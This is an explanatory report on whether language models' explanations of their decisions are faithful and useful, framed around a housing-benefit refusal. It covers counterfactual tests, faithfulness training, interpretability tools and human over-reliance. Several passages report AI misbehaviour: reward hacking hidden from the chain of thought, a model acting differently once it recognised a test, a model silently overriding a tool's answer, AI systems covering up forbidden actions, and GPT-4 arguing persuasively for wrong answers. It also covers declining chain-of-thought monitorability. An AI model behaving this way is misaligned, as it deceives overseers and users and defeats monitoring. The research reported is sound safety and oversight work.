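When asked for the smallest change that would flip their prediction, the models usually changed too little. In the income task, the share of changes that flipped the prediction fell from 97% to 36% on average. No model found the exact smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any task. A claimant who relied on such an answer might reduce her savings to the figure the model gave and be refused again.

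*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found a more favourable result with text. Ten open models, with between one billion and more than 70 billion parameters, edited film reviews and pairs of sentences to try to reverse their own classifications. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The edits generally stayed close to the original text.

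The earlier study by Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. A model can reverse a film review by replacing "terrible" with "great" without knowing its own cutoff, whereas a claim about savings has to name the right number. Eligibility for public services often depends on such numbers.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked the model to identify the main reasons for its classification before editing the text. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that human readers had marked as important, but they reversed the classification less often. A council that judged prompts by how sensible the explanations looked would have chosen the less faithful method.

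### Training for faithfulness

Developers could also reward models for faithful explanations. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained two eight-billion-parameter models this way. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and checked whether the answer changed. In one example, the model has to decide whether Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report in order to help or to take credit. If adding that Jordan "secretly" stayed late changes the answer, a faithful explanation would mention that word.

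The reward for each explanation was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I \\ 0 & \text{if } M \neq I \end{cases}$$

where I is 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it did not, and M is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it does not. An explanation therefore loses the reward for citing something irrelevant as well as for omitting something influential. Most hint experiments check only for omissions. An explanation that cited the claimant's savings when they had made no difference would also mislead her.

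Before training, there was almost no correlation between what changed the models' answers and what their explanations mentioned. Afterwards the correlation rose as high as 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it reached 0.69 on questions from a dataset not used in training. Cheah and colleagues also trained models only to predict whether an insertion would change their answer. They learned to do this about as well, but still rarely mentioned the insertion in their explanations. An unfaithful explanation therefore does not prove that the model lacks the relevant information.

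The improvement carried over to new questions much better than to new kinds of influence. Training on random words helped somewhat with users' opinions in one of the two models, but training on opinions did not help with random words in either. This is a serious limit for a public body, because the influences in a case file are far more varied than one inserted word, and nobody can list them all in advance.

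### An argument to check

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) propose a different use for these explanations in *From Plausible to Actionable*. They describe self-explanations as highly plausible and questionably faithful, but potentially very useful to people who have to make decisions. Herrewijnen works at Utrecht University and the Dutch police's National Police Lab AI.

Its first reason for doubting faithfulness is that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer. This claim is slightly too strong, because a model's attention layers can still use the numbers they computed for the file and the letter while it generates an explanation. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found suggests that models benefit from this. A second reason for doubt is that asking for an explanation can change the answer. If the council adds "explain your reasons" to its instructions,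 it may get a different letter, so it should test the tool again.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also criticise the tests of faithfulness:

- Many tests rely on a single run, although the same input can produce different answers and different explanations.
- Tests assume that similar inputs lead to similar reasoning, but removing a comma can change a model's answer. A test may then credit a fact with an effect that came from the punctuation.
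- Tests that remove words assume that each part of the input contributes separately. A model may give the same answer without those words because it relies on what it learned in training, or it may refuse to answer because the remaining text looks odd.

These objections are good reasons to distrust any single score, but testing can still be useful. Researchers can repeat each run and add an irrelevant sentence of the same length to see how often the answer changes anyway. The third objection applies mainly to tests that remove something. It applies less to hint experiments, which add something, and to the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, which compared complete and realistic cases.

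The paper proposes treating the explanation as an argument that a person evaluates. In medicine, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Different models could also generate arguments for different conclusions. But the paper warns that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which seems to undermine the proposal.

The two positions are compatible if the warning applies only when someone relies on the explanation to understand the model. An auditor checking the tool for bias needs a faithful explanation, but a caseworker deciding whether the claimant had a good reason does not. Suppose the model replies that the claimant missed appointments on two dates and gave no explanation for either. The caseworker can look up both dates in the file and find the hospital letter, which shows that the reply is wrong about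 one of them. This check works whether or not the two dates influenced the original draft.

But it works only if she opens the file, and convincing explanations can make people less likely to notice errors. Reading an argument also won't show her the evidence it leaves out. She would do better to ask for the strongest case for granting support, with page numbers, because a search for favourable evidence is more likely to turn up the hospital letter.

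The council also cannot adopt the model's reply as its own reasons after a complaint. In the *Ermakov* case, the court rejected an officer's later reasons even though the officer had taken part in the decision. There is less basis for treating a reply the model generated in June as the reason for a refusal sent in March.

### Less of the reasoning in writing

A chain of thought is most informative when the model cannot solve the problem without it, but newer models increasingly can. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also notes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra did worse than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on "monitorability", meaning how much an observer can detect about a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought.

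OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes nearly 30 pages to monitorability and includes an outside evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers had also said publicly that Astra reasons less in visible text. It notes that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

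The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how stages of development affect a model's ability to reason without a written chain of thought and to control what the chain contains. Reasoning without a written chain improves as base models get better at predicting text and with some changes in architecture. Control over the chain can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on model-generated text. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

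None of these reports measures how well a chain of thought explains an administrative letter. A model that can reason without writing may still write out its reasoning for a housing file, but the council has less reason to assume so, and a finding about last year's model may not apply to its replacement. Researchers have also begun to find unstated content by translating a model's activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes using this method to find unstated signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was treating a situation as a test.

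Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less trustworthy. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat. When this pressure was strong, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. They recommended that developers avoid putting such pressure on the chain of thought.

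An instruction in a prompt is much weaker than training, but it could have a similar effect. If the council tells its tool to avoid medical detail, the claimant's health might stay out of the chain of thought and the letter but still influence the outcome. The council could test this by changing the medical evidence and comparing the drafts.

The council would often not see the full chain of thought. OpenAI began withholding it with its first reasoning model in 2024, partly for competitive reasons, and large providers now often give customers only a model-generated summary. That summary can leave out the one sentence that mentions the manager's note, just as the summary of the file left out the hospital letter. If the council ran an open-weight model on its own computers, it could store the whole chain with each letter, and an auditor could at least read everything the model wrote before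 it drafted the refusal.

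## Can the computation inside the model be read?

Everything a language model writes, including any chain of thought, comes from its activations, which whoever runs the model can record. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and produces a list of 16,384 numbers for each token at every layer. That makes about two million numbers per token and more than 800 million for a letter of 400 tokens. They would fit on a memory stick, but it is very hard to find out what they mean.

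Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by more than twenty authors from companies and universities, catalogues problems the field has yet to solve. If the work succeeded, the council could learn how the model got from the file to the words "without good reason", and not only which pages mattered or what the model wrote about itself.

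### Splitting activations into features

Examining single neurons is a poor way to begin reading a model's computation, because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. This is possible because, although only two directions on a sheet of paper can be at right angles, a space of 16,384 dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. If each concept has its own direction and only a few concepts are active at once, they hardly interfere with one another.

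A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover those directions. Researchers train it on a large collection of activations from the model they are studying. It takes one list of activations, x, turns it into a much longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from f:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

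ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the values of W and b. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and each feature has a direction, stored as a column of W_dec. In the basic version, training minimises

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers also fix the length of each column of W_dec, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking f and enlarging the columns. If λ is small, the reconstruction is accurate but uses too many features to read. Raising λ reduces the number of features but makes the reconstruction less accurate. In the housing letter, the activations at "missed" might be 3.1 times a feature for appointments, plus 1.4 times a feature for official letters,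 plus a remainder that no feature covers.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, but it doesn't show how the model computes the next activations from them. A transcoder comes closer to showing this. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a block of neurons that processes the information at each token. A transcoder learns to predict the block's output from its input, again with only a few features active at a time, so it can take the block's place.

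Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version in which each feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the output of the neurons there and in every later layer. They trained it to minimise

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\bigl(c\,\|W^{\ell}_{dec,i}\|\,a^{\ell}_i\bigr)$$

Here y is the real output of the neurons at layer ℓ, ŷ is the transcoder's prediction, a is the strength of feature i, and W_dec,i holds the numbers that determine what the feature adds to the prediction. The constants λ and c set the size and shape of the penalty. Because tanh levels off, making a strong feature stronger barely increases the penalty, so the penalty depends mainly on the number of active features.

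The largest transcoder in the study for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features. On average, about 235 were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features, trained for an 18-layer research model, had an average of 88 active per token and an error of about 11.5%.

A new feature has only a number, so researchers label it by collecting the passages of text in which it is most active and looking at which next tokens it makes more likely. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular words, and those in late layers tend to make particular words more likely, so both are fairly easy to label. The ones in between are more abstract. A language model can propose labels, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable.

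Even a careful label can be wrong or incomplete. In a study of the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the researchers grouped a feature under "Michael Jordan" because it responded to the name and helped produce "basketball", but the feature is more active on the word "synergy". If a council found a feature labelled "unreliable person" active in its letter, it would need to know what else activates that feature before drawing any conclusion about the claimant.

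### Following one output back to the input

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features affected one another as the model produced a single token. To make one, Ameisen and colleagues first build a replacement model, in which the transcoder's features replace the neurons. On its own, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the prompts in a test set that excluded the easiest ones.

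Researchers therefore correct the copy for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add an error term, the difference between the original neurons' output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention weights at the values the original model computed. With these corrections, the copy gives exactly the same output as the original whatever its features mean, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

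Freezing attention has a useful effect on the mathematics. Once attention is fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here, a is the strength of the source feature s, w is the weight of its connection to the target t on this prompt, and h is the target's total input. Suppose a feature for appointments has a strength of 2 and a connection of 0.3 to a feature for failing to attend. It contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to that feature's input. If everything else contributes 0.9, the appointments feature supplies 40% of the total. An error term can also contribute to a feature, but it has no incoming connections, so its contribution can't be traced back any further.

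Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. To find the ones worth reading, the researchers take the size of each contribution, ignore its sign, and rescale so that the contributions to each feature add up to one. If Ã is the table of these shares, then the influence of every feature on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B = \tilde{A} + \tilde{A}^2 + \tilde{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \tilde{A})^{-1} - I$$

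The squared table covers two-step paths, the cubed table three-step paths, and so on. The software then drops the features with little influence on the output. For one prompt about an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, which roughly means that features, rather than errors or discarded nodes, accounted for 87% of the important inputs. The default setting left 55 nodes, few enough for a person to study, but they explain less, with a score of 0.70.

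*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the simplest example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed two paths to this answer. In the stronger path, the model first identified the state. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The weaker path was a learned association that ran directly from Dallas to "Austin".

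A graph describes the corrected copy, so the researchers tested it on the real model by changing its activations:

- When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it gave completions that were not capitals.
- When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

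This is much stronger evidence than a convincing diagram because it shows an intermediate step that appears in neither the input nor the output, and because the change of answer was predictable from the graph. A test that only removes words from the prompt could not have shown this.

The method has also shown that a model's account of its own arithmetic was false. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used one group of features for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. But Lindsey and colleagues report that when the model was asked how it had done such a sum, it described carrying the 1, as taught in schools.

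Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and warned that even the successes captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Across prompts, the graphs predicted real effects fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72 between the predicted influence of one feature on another and the measured effect of removing the first. But when the researchers disturbed both the real model and the corrected copy, the results diverged more with each layer. The transcoder can also leave out steps in a process. In one example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version showed a single step.

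Frozen attention leaves a more serious gap for the housing case. In another prompt, the 18-layer model had to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". In the graph, the word "National" had almost no influence. The researchers suspect that the word acted mainly by directing the model's attention elsewhere, and the graph treats attention as fixed. The claimant complains that the summary ignored a hospital letter. Whether information from that letter reached the summary depends largely on attention, so an attribution graph would show that little had arrived but not why.

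Another obstacle is that these prompts were a sentence or two long, while the claimant's file is sixty pages. Each graph also explains only one token, so someone would have to choose which token to examine. "Without" is the obvious candidate, but if the words before it made it almost inevitable, its graph would show mostly grammar.

### Turning activations into sentences

Labelling features and reading graphs takes skilled people a long time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic tried to describe the activations directly in ordinary language. Their natural language autoencoder, published in May 2026, consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

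The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. At one position in that prompt, the software replaces the token's usual embedding with the list of activations to explain, and the verbaliser generates a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, receives those paragraphs and tries to work out the original numbers. Training reduces the difference between the two:

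$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|h - R(z)\bigr\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

Here h is the activation list, V is the verbaliser, z is the text it generates and R is the reconstructor. The idea is that a text from which one can recover the activations must contain much of the information in them. The researchers measure success as the share of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

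A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, h̄, and 1 is perfect.

This loss does not require the text to make sense, so the two models could develop a code that only they can use. Some early attempts did produce gibberish while the score rose. The researchers therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the verbaliser for descriptions that the reconstructor could use and penalising it for drifting too far from its earlier style. The score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

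To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and nobody knows whether that part is noise or information an auditor would want.

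The method's best success came from investigating a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a message written entirely in English. In one such conversation, the descriptions kept mentioning a Russian speaker before the only plausible clue in the message, the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a different language. This made them suspect that someone had translated the requests in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

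This is close to what an auditor would want for "without good reason", because it traced an odd output to a cause the developer could fix. But the descriptions only suggested where to look, and the proof came from the training data, which a council doesn't have.

The second case matters to any office that connects a model to a calculator or database. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's answer. The descriptions indicated that it had already computed 491 while reading the question. An attribution graph supported this, as features for a number ending in 91 outweighed those for the tool's result. The model's answer was correct in this case, but it would be a problem for a benefits office if a model presented its own estimate as the output of the official calculator.

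The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by editing it. Given a first line ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet, Opus 4.6 wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at that point. The new line then usually ended in "mouse" or "house", but the procedure worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers also tried a more direct test, replacing the activations outright with the edited version, but this had no effect on Opus 4.6.

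The descriptions also contain many false statements, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training. One description of a text about Korean historical records wrongly stated that the text cited a particular royal chronicle. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about names or quotations, and statements that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. If a description of the housing letter mentioned "a claimant who missed three hearings", an auditor could therefore take the theme seriously and ignore the number.

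Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure this only for statements about the text, which anyone can compare with the text. Nobody can check a statement such as "the model regards this person as unreliable" in the same way. The verbaliser is a large language model, so it could describe something plausible that the activations do not contain. A sparse autoencoder is less able to add such content because it only multiplies and adds numbers.

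When the researchers compared the two methods, however, the natural language autoencoder's sentences were more useful than sparse autoencoders. The researchers took a version of Haiku that a team had trained to exploit known biases in the system that graded it, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and had AI agents investigate why it behaved oddly. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find the cause without seeing any training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The result depended on which layer the researchers examined. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not what connected them.

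The method is practical only for short passages. Each description is about 500 tokens long and covers the activations at a single token. If a page of the claimant's file is also about 500 tokens, the whole file is about 30,000 tokens, and describing it would take 15 million. The researchers consider anything beyond about 10,000 input tokens impractical. Describing only the 400-token letter would be feasible, but somebody would have to read 200,000 tokens of partly false prose or have another model summarise it.

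The Jacobian lens, a tool that needs less computation, uses a single fixed calculation per layer to read concepts as individual words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, mainly because it discards groups of activations that give poor readings. They ask readers to treat the work as something a colleague might report at a lab meeting.

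### Models built to be interpretable

All these methods are ways of trying to understand a model after training. The alternative is to design the model so that it has to base its output on concepts people can read. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network predicts a set of named concepts and another part computes the answer from those concepts alone. A model that identifies birds, for example, first predicts the colour of the wings and the shape of the beak.

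In 2020 Koh and colleagues measured how the bottleneck affects accuracy. On a test with 200 species of birds, an ordinary network was wrong 17.5% of the time. The bottleneck version was wrong 19.9% of the time if the researchers trained both parts together and about 24% if they trained them separately. In grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy and seemed to improve it slightly. An expert could also correct a concept, such as a wrongly reported bone spur, and see the grade change.

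That works for X-rays because doctors already agree on what to look for. A model that writes letters may need any concept, and nobody can list them all in advance. Guide Labs released a language model called Steerling-8B in February 2026 to try to address this problem. Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 experiment with heat maps and random weights, co-founded the company. Steerling-8B predicts each token from about 33,000 concepts that the company named beforehand, about 100,000 that the model found in training, and a remainder for everything else.

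Because the contributions are simply added together, a user can see how much each concept raised or lowered the probability of a word. If the council's tool worked this way, an auditor could see that "non-compliance" had contributed more to "without good reason" than "illness" had. But an ordinary neural network computes how active each concept is, so the auditor would still not know why "illness" was so weakly active. The concepts that the model learned on its own also need labels, and these can be wrong, as they can for the features of a sparse autoencoder.

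Guide Labs said the model had about 90% of the capability of existing models and was trained on less data. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the interpretable design on capability, because the amount of training data also differs. Measuring that effect would require two models of the same size and training, one with the concepts and one without. The experiment with birds made such a comparison, but those networks only chose from a list of species. The Guide Labs model is also small for 2026, with eight billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement from its interpretability team, acknowledges some progress on models of this type but reports no sign that they will become cheap enough for the most advanced systems.

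### Two leading teams change direction

In that statement, the team mainly announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and said it was disappointed with what it and others had achieved. Most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour the team now cared about, which involves large models, long chains of thought and many actions in a row. Also, when a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment understates what the disabled part did.

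The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them harshly. The reconstruction error seemed unlikely to disappear, and researchers could not tell from a better score on it what the tool could be used for. They had predicted that a classifier built on sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. They still found sparse autoencoders valuable for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but concluded that a purpose-made set of examples works better once a researcher knows what to look for.

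They now start from a practical task with a measurable result and try the simplest method first. Their example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared to misbehave in 0% of safety tests but had become much better at recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts, one of which suggested a test, to compute a direction in the model's activations. When they subtracted this direction, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers had only a rough understanding of the model's internal workings, and sparse autoencoders had not done better.

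Anthropic's own team, which produced the attribution graphs and the natural language autoencoder, followed a year later. In an update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that the team used to try to fully understand how neural networks work by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives priority to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing it out, so people who monitor them depend more on the activations. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to investigate why and explain it to the public.

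Google DeepMind says that full reverse-engineering is one bet among several and that others need not stop pursuing it. But given the two announcements, a government would be unwise to plan on having a tool within a few years that can extract a complete explanation from any model. The new priorities are closer to an auditor's needs in one respect, because an auditor of the housing tool would also be tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause. However, these teams worry about sabotage and deception, and few of their experiments resemble a summary that leaves out a hospital letter.

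The company Goodfire has moved in the opposite direction. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an old image model in which almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. One famous neuron in the model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Later design improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data. Cammarata believes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

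A companion study of language models supports part of this. According to the summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the models' prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one identifiable role, and automatically written descriptions of them could be used to predict when they would be active. If these results hold up, researchers could draw graphs of the real model instead of an imperfect copy with error terms.

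There are reasons to wait before accepting the result. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoder features with ordinary neurons in their own models and found the features clearly better on every measure. A list of what each neuron responds to also wouldn't explain how a model wrote a particular letter. And testingthewaters points out that outsiders can't tell whether the result applies to the leading companies' models, because those companies keep their designs secret.

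### Who can use these methods

Lack of access is a more immediate problem for public bodies than any of these disagreements. Every method for reading a model's computation needs the model's activations, so a council that uses a closed model through an API cannot use these methods.

The developer could do it on the council's behalf. It would not need to have saved the activations in March. The weights of a given version do not change, so it could recompute the activations by feeding the same file and the finished letter back through the model. The random choices would not matter because the letter's words are already fixed, and only small rounding differences would remain. But the developer would need to have kept that version of the model, and it would need the complete input, including the hidden instructions and any retrieved documents. It would also be investigating its own product, with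 methods that leave a lot of room for judgement about which features to label and which paths to show.

A council that runs an open-weight model has more options. Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, software for making attribution graphs of such models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and Goodfire, have since reproduced and extended the work on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models' features. However, the software works only if somebody has already trained transcoders for the model, and many of the models a council might choose have none.

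Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have also published their code, along with trained natural language autoencoders for several open models. Training a new one is expensive, but a national agency could afford it. For Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized model from Google, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. An autoencoder trained on one version of a model seems to work on fine-tuned versions of it, though the researchers did not study this closely.

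Skilled staff would then be the scarcest resource. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface for reading graphs takes time to master, and testing a graph's explanation requires someone who can decide which features to suppress and what result would count against it. Housing departments don't employ such people. A national audit office or a university could more plausibly do the work once, for an open model that many councils use, and look for general faults such as a tendency to omit medical evidence.

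## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Even if a national audit office examined the model and found its explanations reasonably accurate, the caseworker would still have to decide whether to sign the draft refusal, with a summary and a paragraph of reasons in front of her. The reasons might lead her to the missing hospital letter, or they might only make her more comfortable with the refusal.

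Researchers call the second outcome over-reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines it as accepting a system's incorrect output or inappropriately delegating a decision to the system. Automation bias is the general tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations.

An experiment can detect over-reliance only if the model is sometimes wrong and the researchers report those cases separately. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about trustworthiness, and a model's explanations improved their accuracy by 29%. But anyone who follows a mostly correct model will score better, even if they notice none of its mistakes, so this overall gain is little evidence that the explanations helped volunteers catch errors.

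### Right answers and wrong ones

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, meaning supporting details, and some with links to sources.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
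|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the changes in acceptance matter more than the overall rates. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

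On these figures, whether explanations are worth having depends on how often the model is right. When half of the model's answers were wrong, explanations raised the share of questions people got right from 44.5% to 47.7%. If the same rates held for a model that was right 90% of the time, the share would rise from about 63% to 72%. A department that measured only average accuracy would call this a success, even though its staff would miss more of the model's mistakes than they would without explanations.

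The experiment is also evidence that more explanation is not always better. When people already had sources, adding an explanation raised their acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

### Good arguments for bad answers

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024), researchers asked GPT-4 to convince readers of a tempting but wrong answer to each of 500 common-sense questions. Raters scored how convincing the answers were as 1, 3 or 5, and the average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 after they read GPT-4's arguments. Arguments from two other models of that period raised the average by 0.1 or less.

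In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings, on a five-point scale, of how plausible 200 answers to everyday questions were. An argument for a wrong answer raised that answer's rating by about 0.46 points. An argument for a right answer lowered that answer's rating, by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on another. Palta and colleagues suggest that people start to doubt an obvious fact when someone argues that it is plausible.

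*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) showed 205 people 40 questions each, 30 of them with a wrong answer and an explanation defending it. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on. When they relied on the explanation, which was most of the time, their trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76.

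The most persuasive explanations combined statistics or citations with a neutral tone, roughly like that of an official letter. People who judged answers by well-written explanations could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, while those who knew something about the subject did much better. The study doesn't show that explanations increased trust, because the researchers had removed the least convincing explanations beforehand and had no comparison group that saw answers without explanations.

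### When readers could check the reasoning

Explanations sometimes help people catch errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of task and reports nearly opposite results.

In the first, 27 people tried to identify the missing panel in visual patterns. They answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, however, rose only after they saw the explanation.

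The second task used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, received answers from ChatGPT-5, and the researchers picked questions so that 60% of the answers were right. People who saw only the model's answer scored 48.5%. Those who also saw its explanation scored 72.5%, which was better than the model's 60%. They followed more of its right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). Explanations written by human experts helped much less, and people who saw them scored 55.5%.

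The most likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it. Someone who reads "the passage says all the managers attended" can check the passage. A description of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture, and readers could not check Theta's factual claims against the question at all. Cohen and colleagues did not test this directly. Even in the best group, people left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

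The housing case falls somewhere in between. The caseworker can check factual claims against the file, but the file is sixty pages long, while an LSAT passage is one paragraph. Her task is more like the logic questions when an explanation cites page 41 than when it refers to "a pattern of non-engagement", which gives her nothing specific to look up.

### Formats that helped, and where

Links to sources helped in the experiment with Theta, even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. The people who opened sources also took about twice as long on each question, and they may have been more careful to begin with. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly relevant, which is not true of every tool.

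Visible contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. In one inconsistent explanation, Theta gave population figures that did not fit its conclusion about whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. This is an argument against tools that polish a draft until it reads smoothly, because they may remove a clue that something is wrong.

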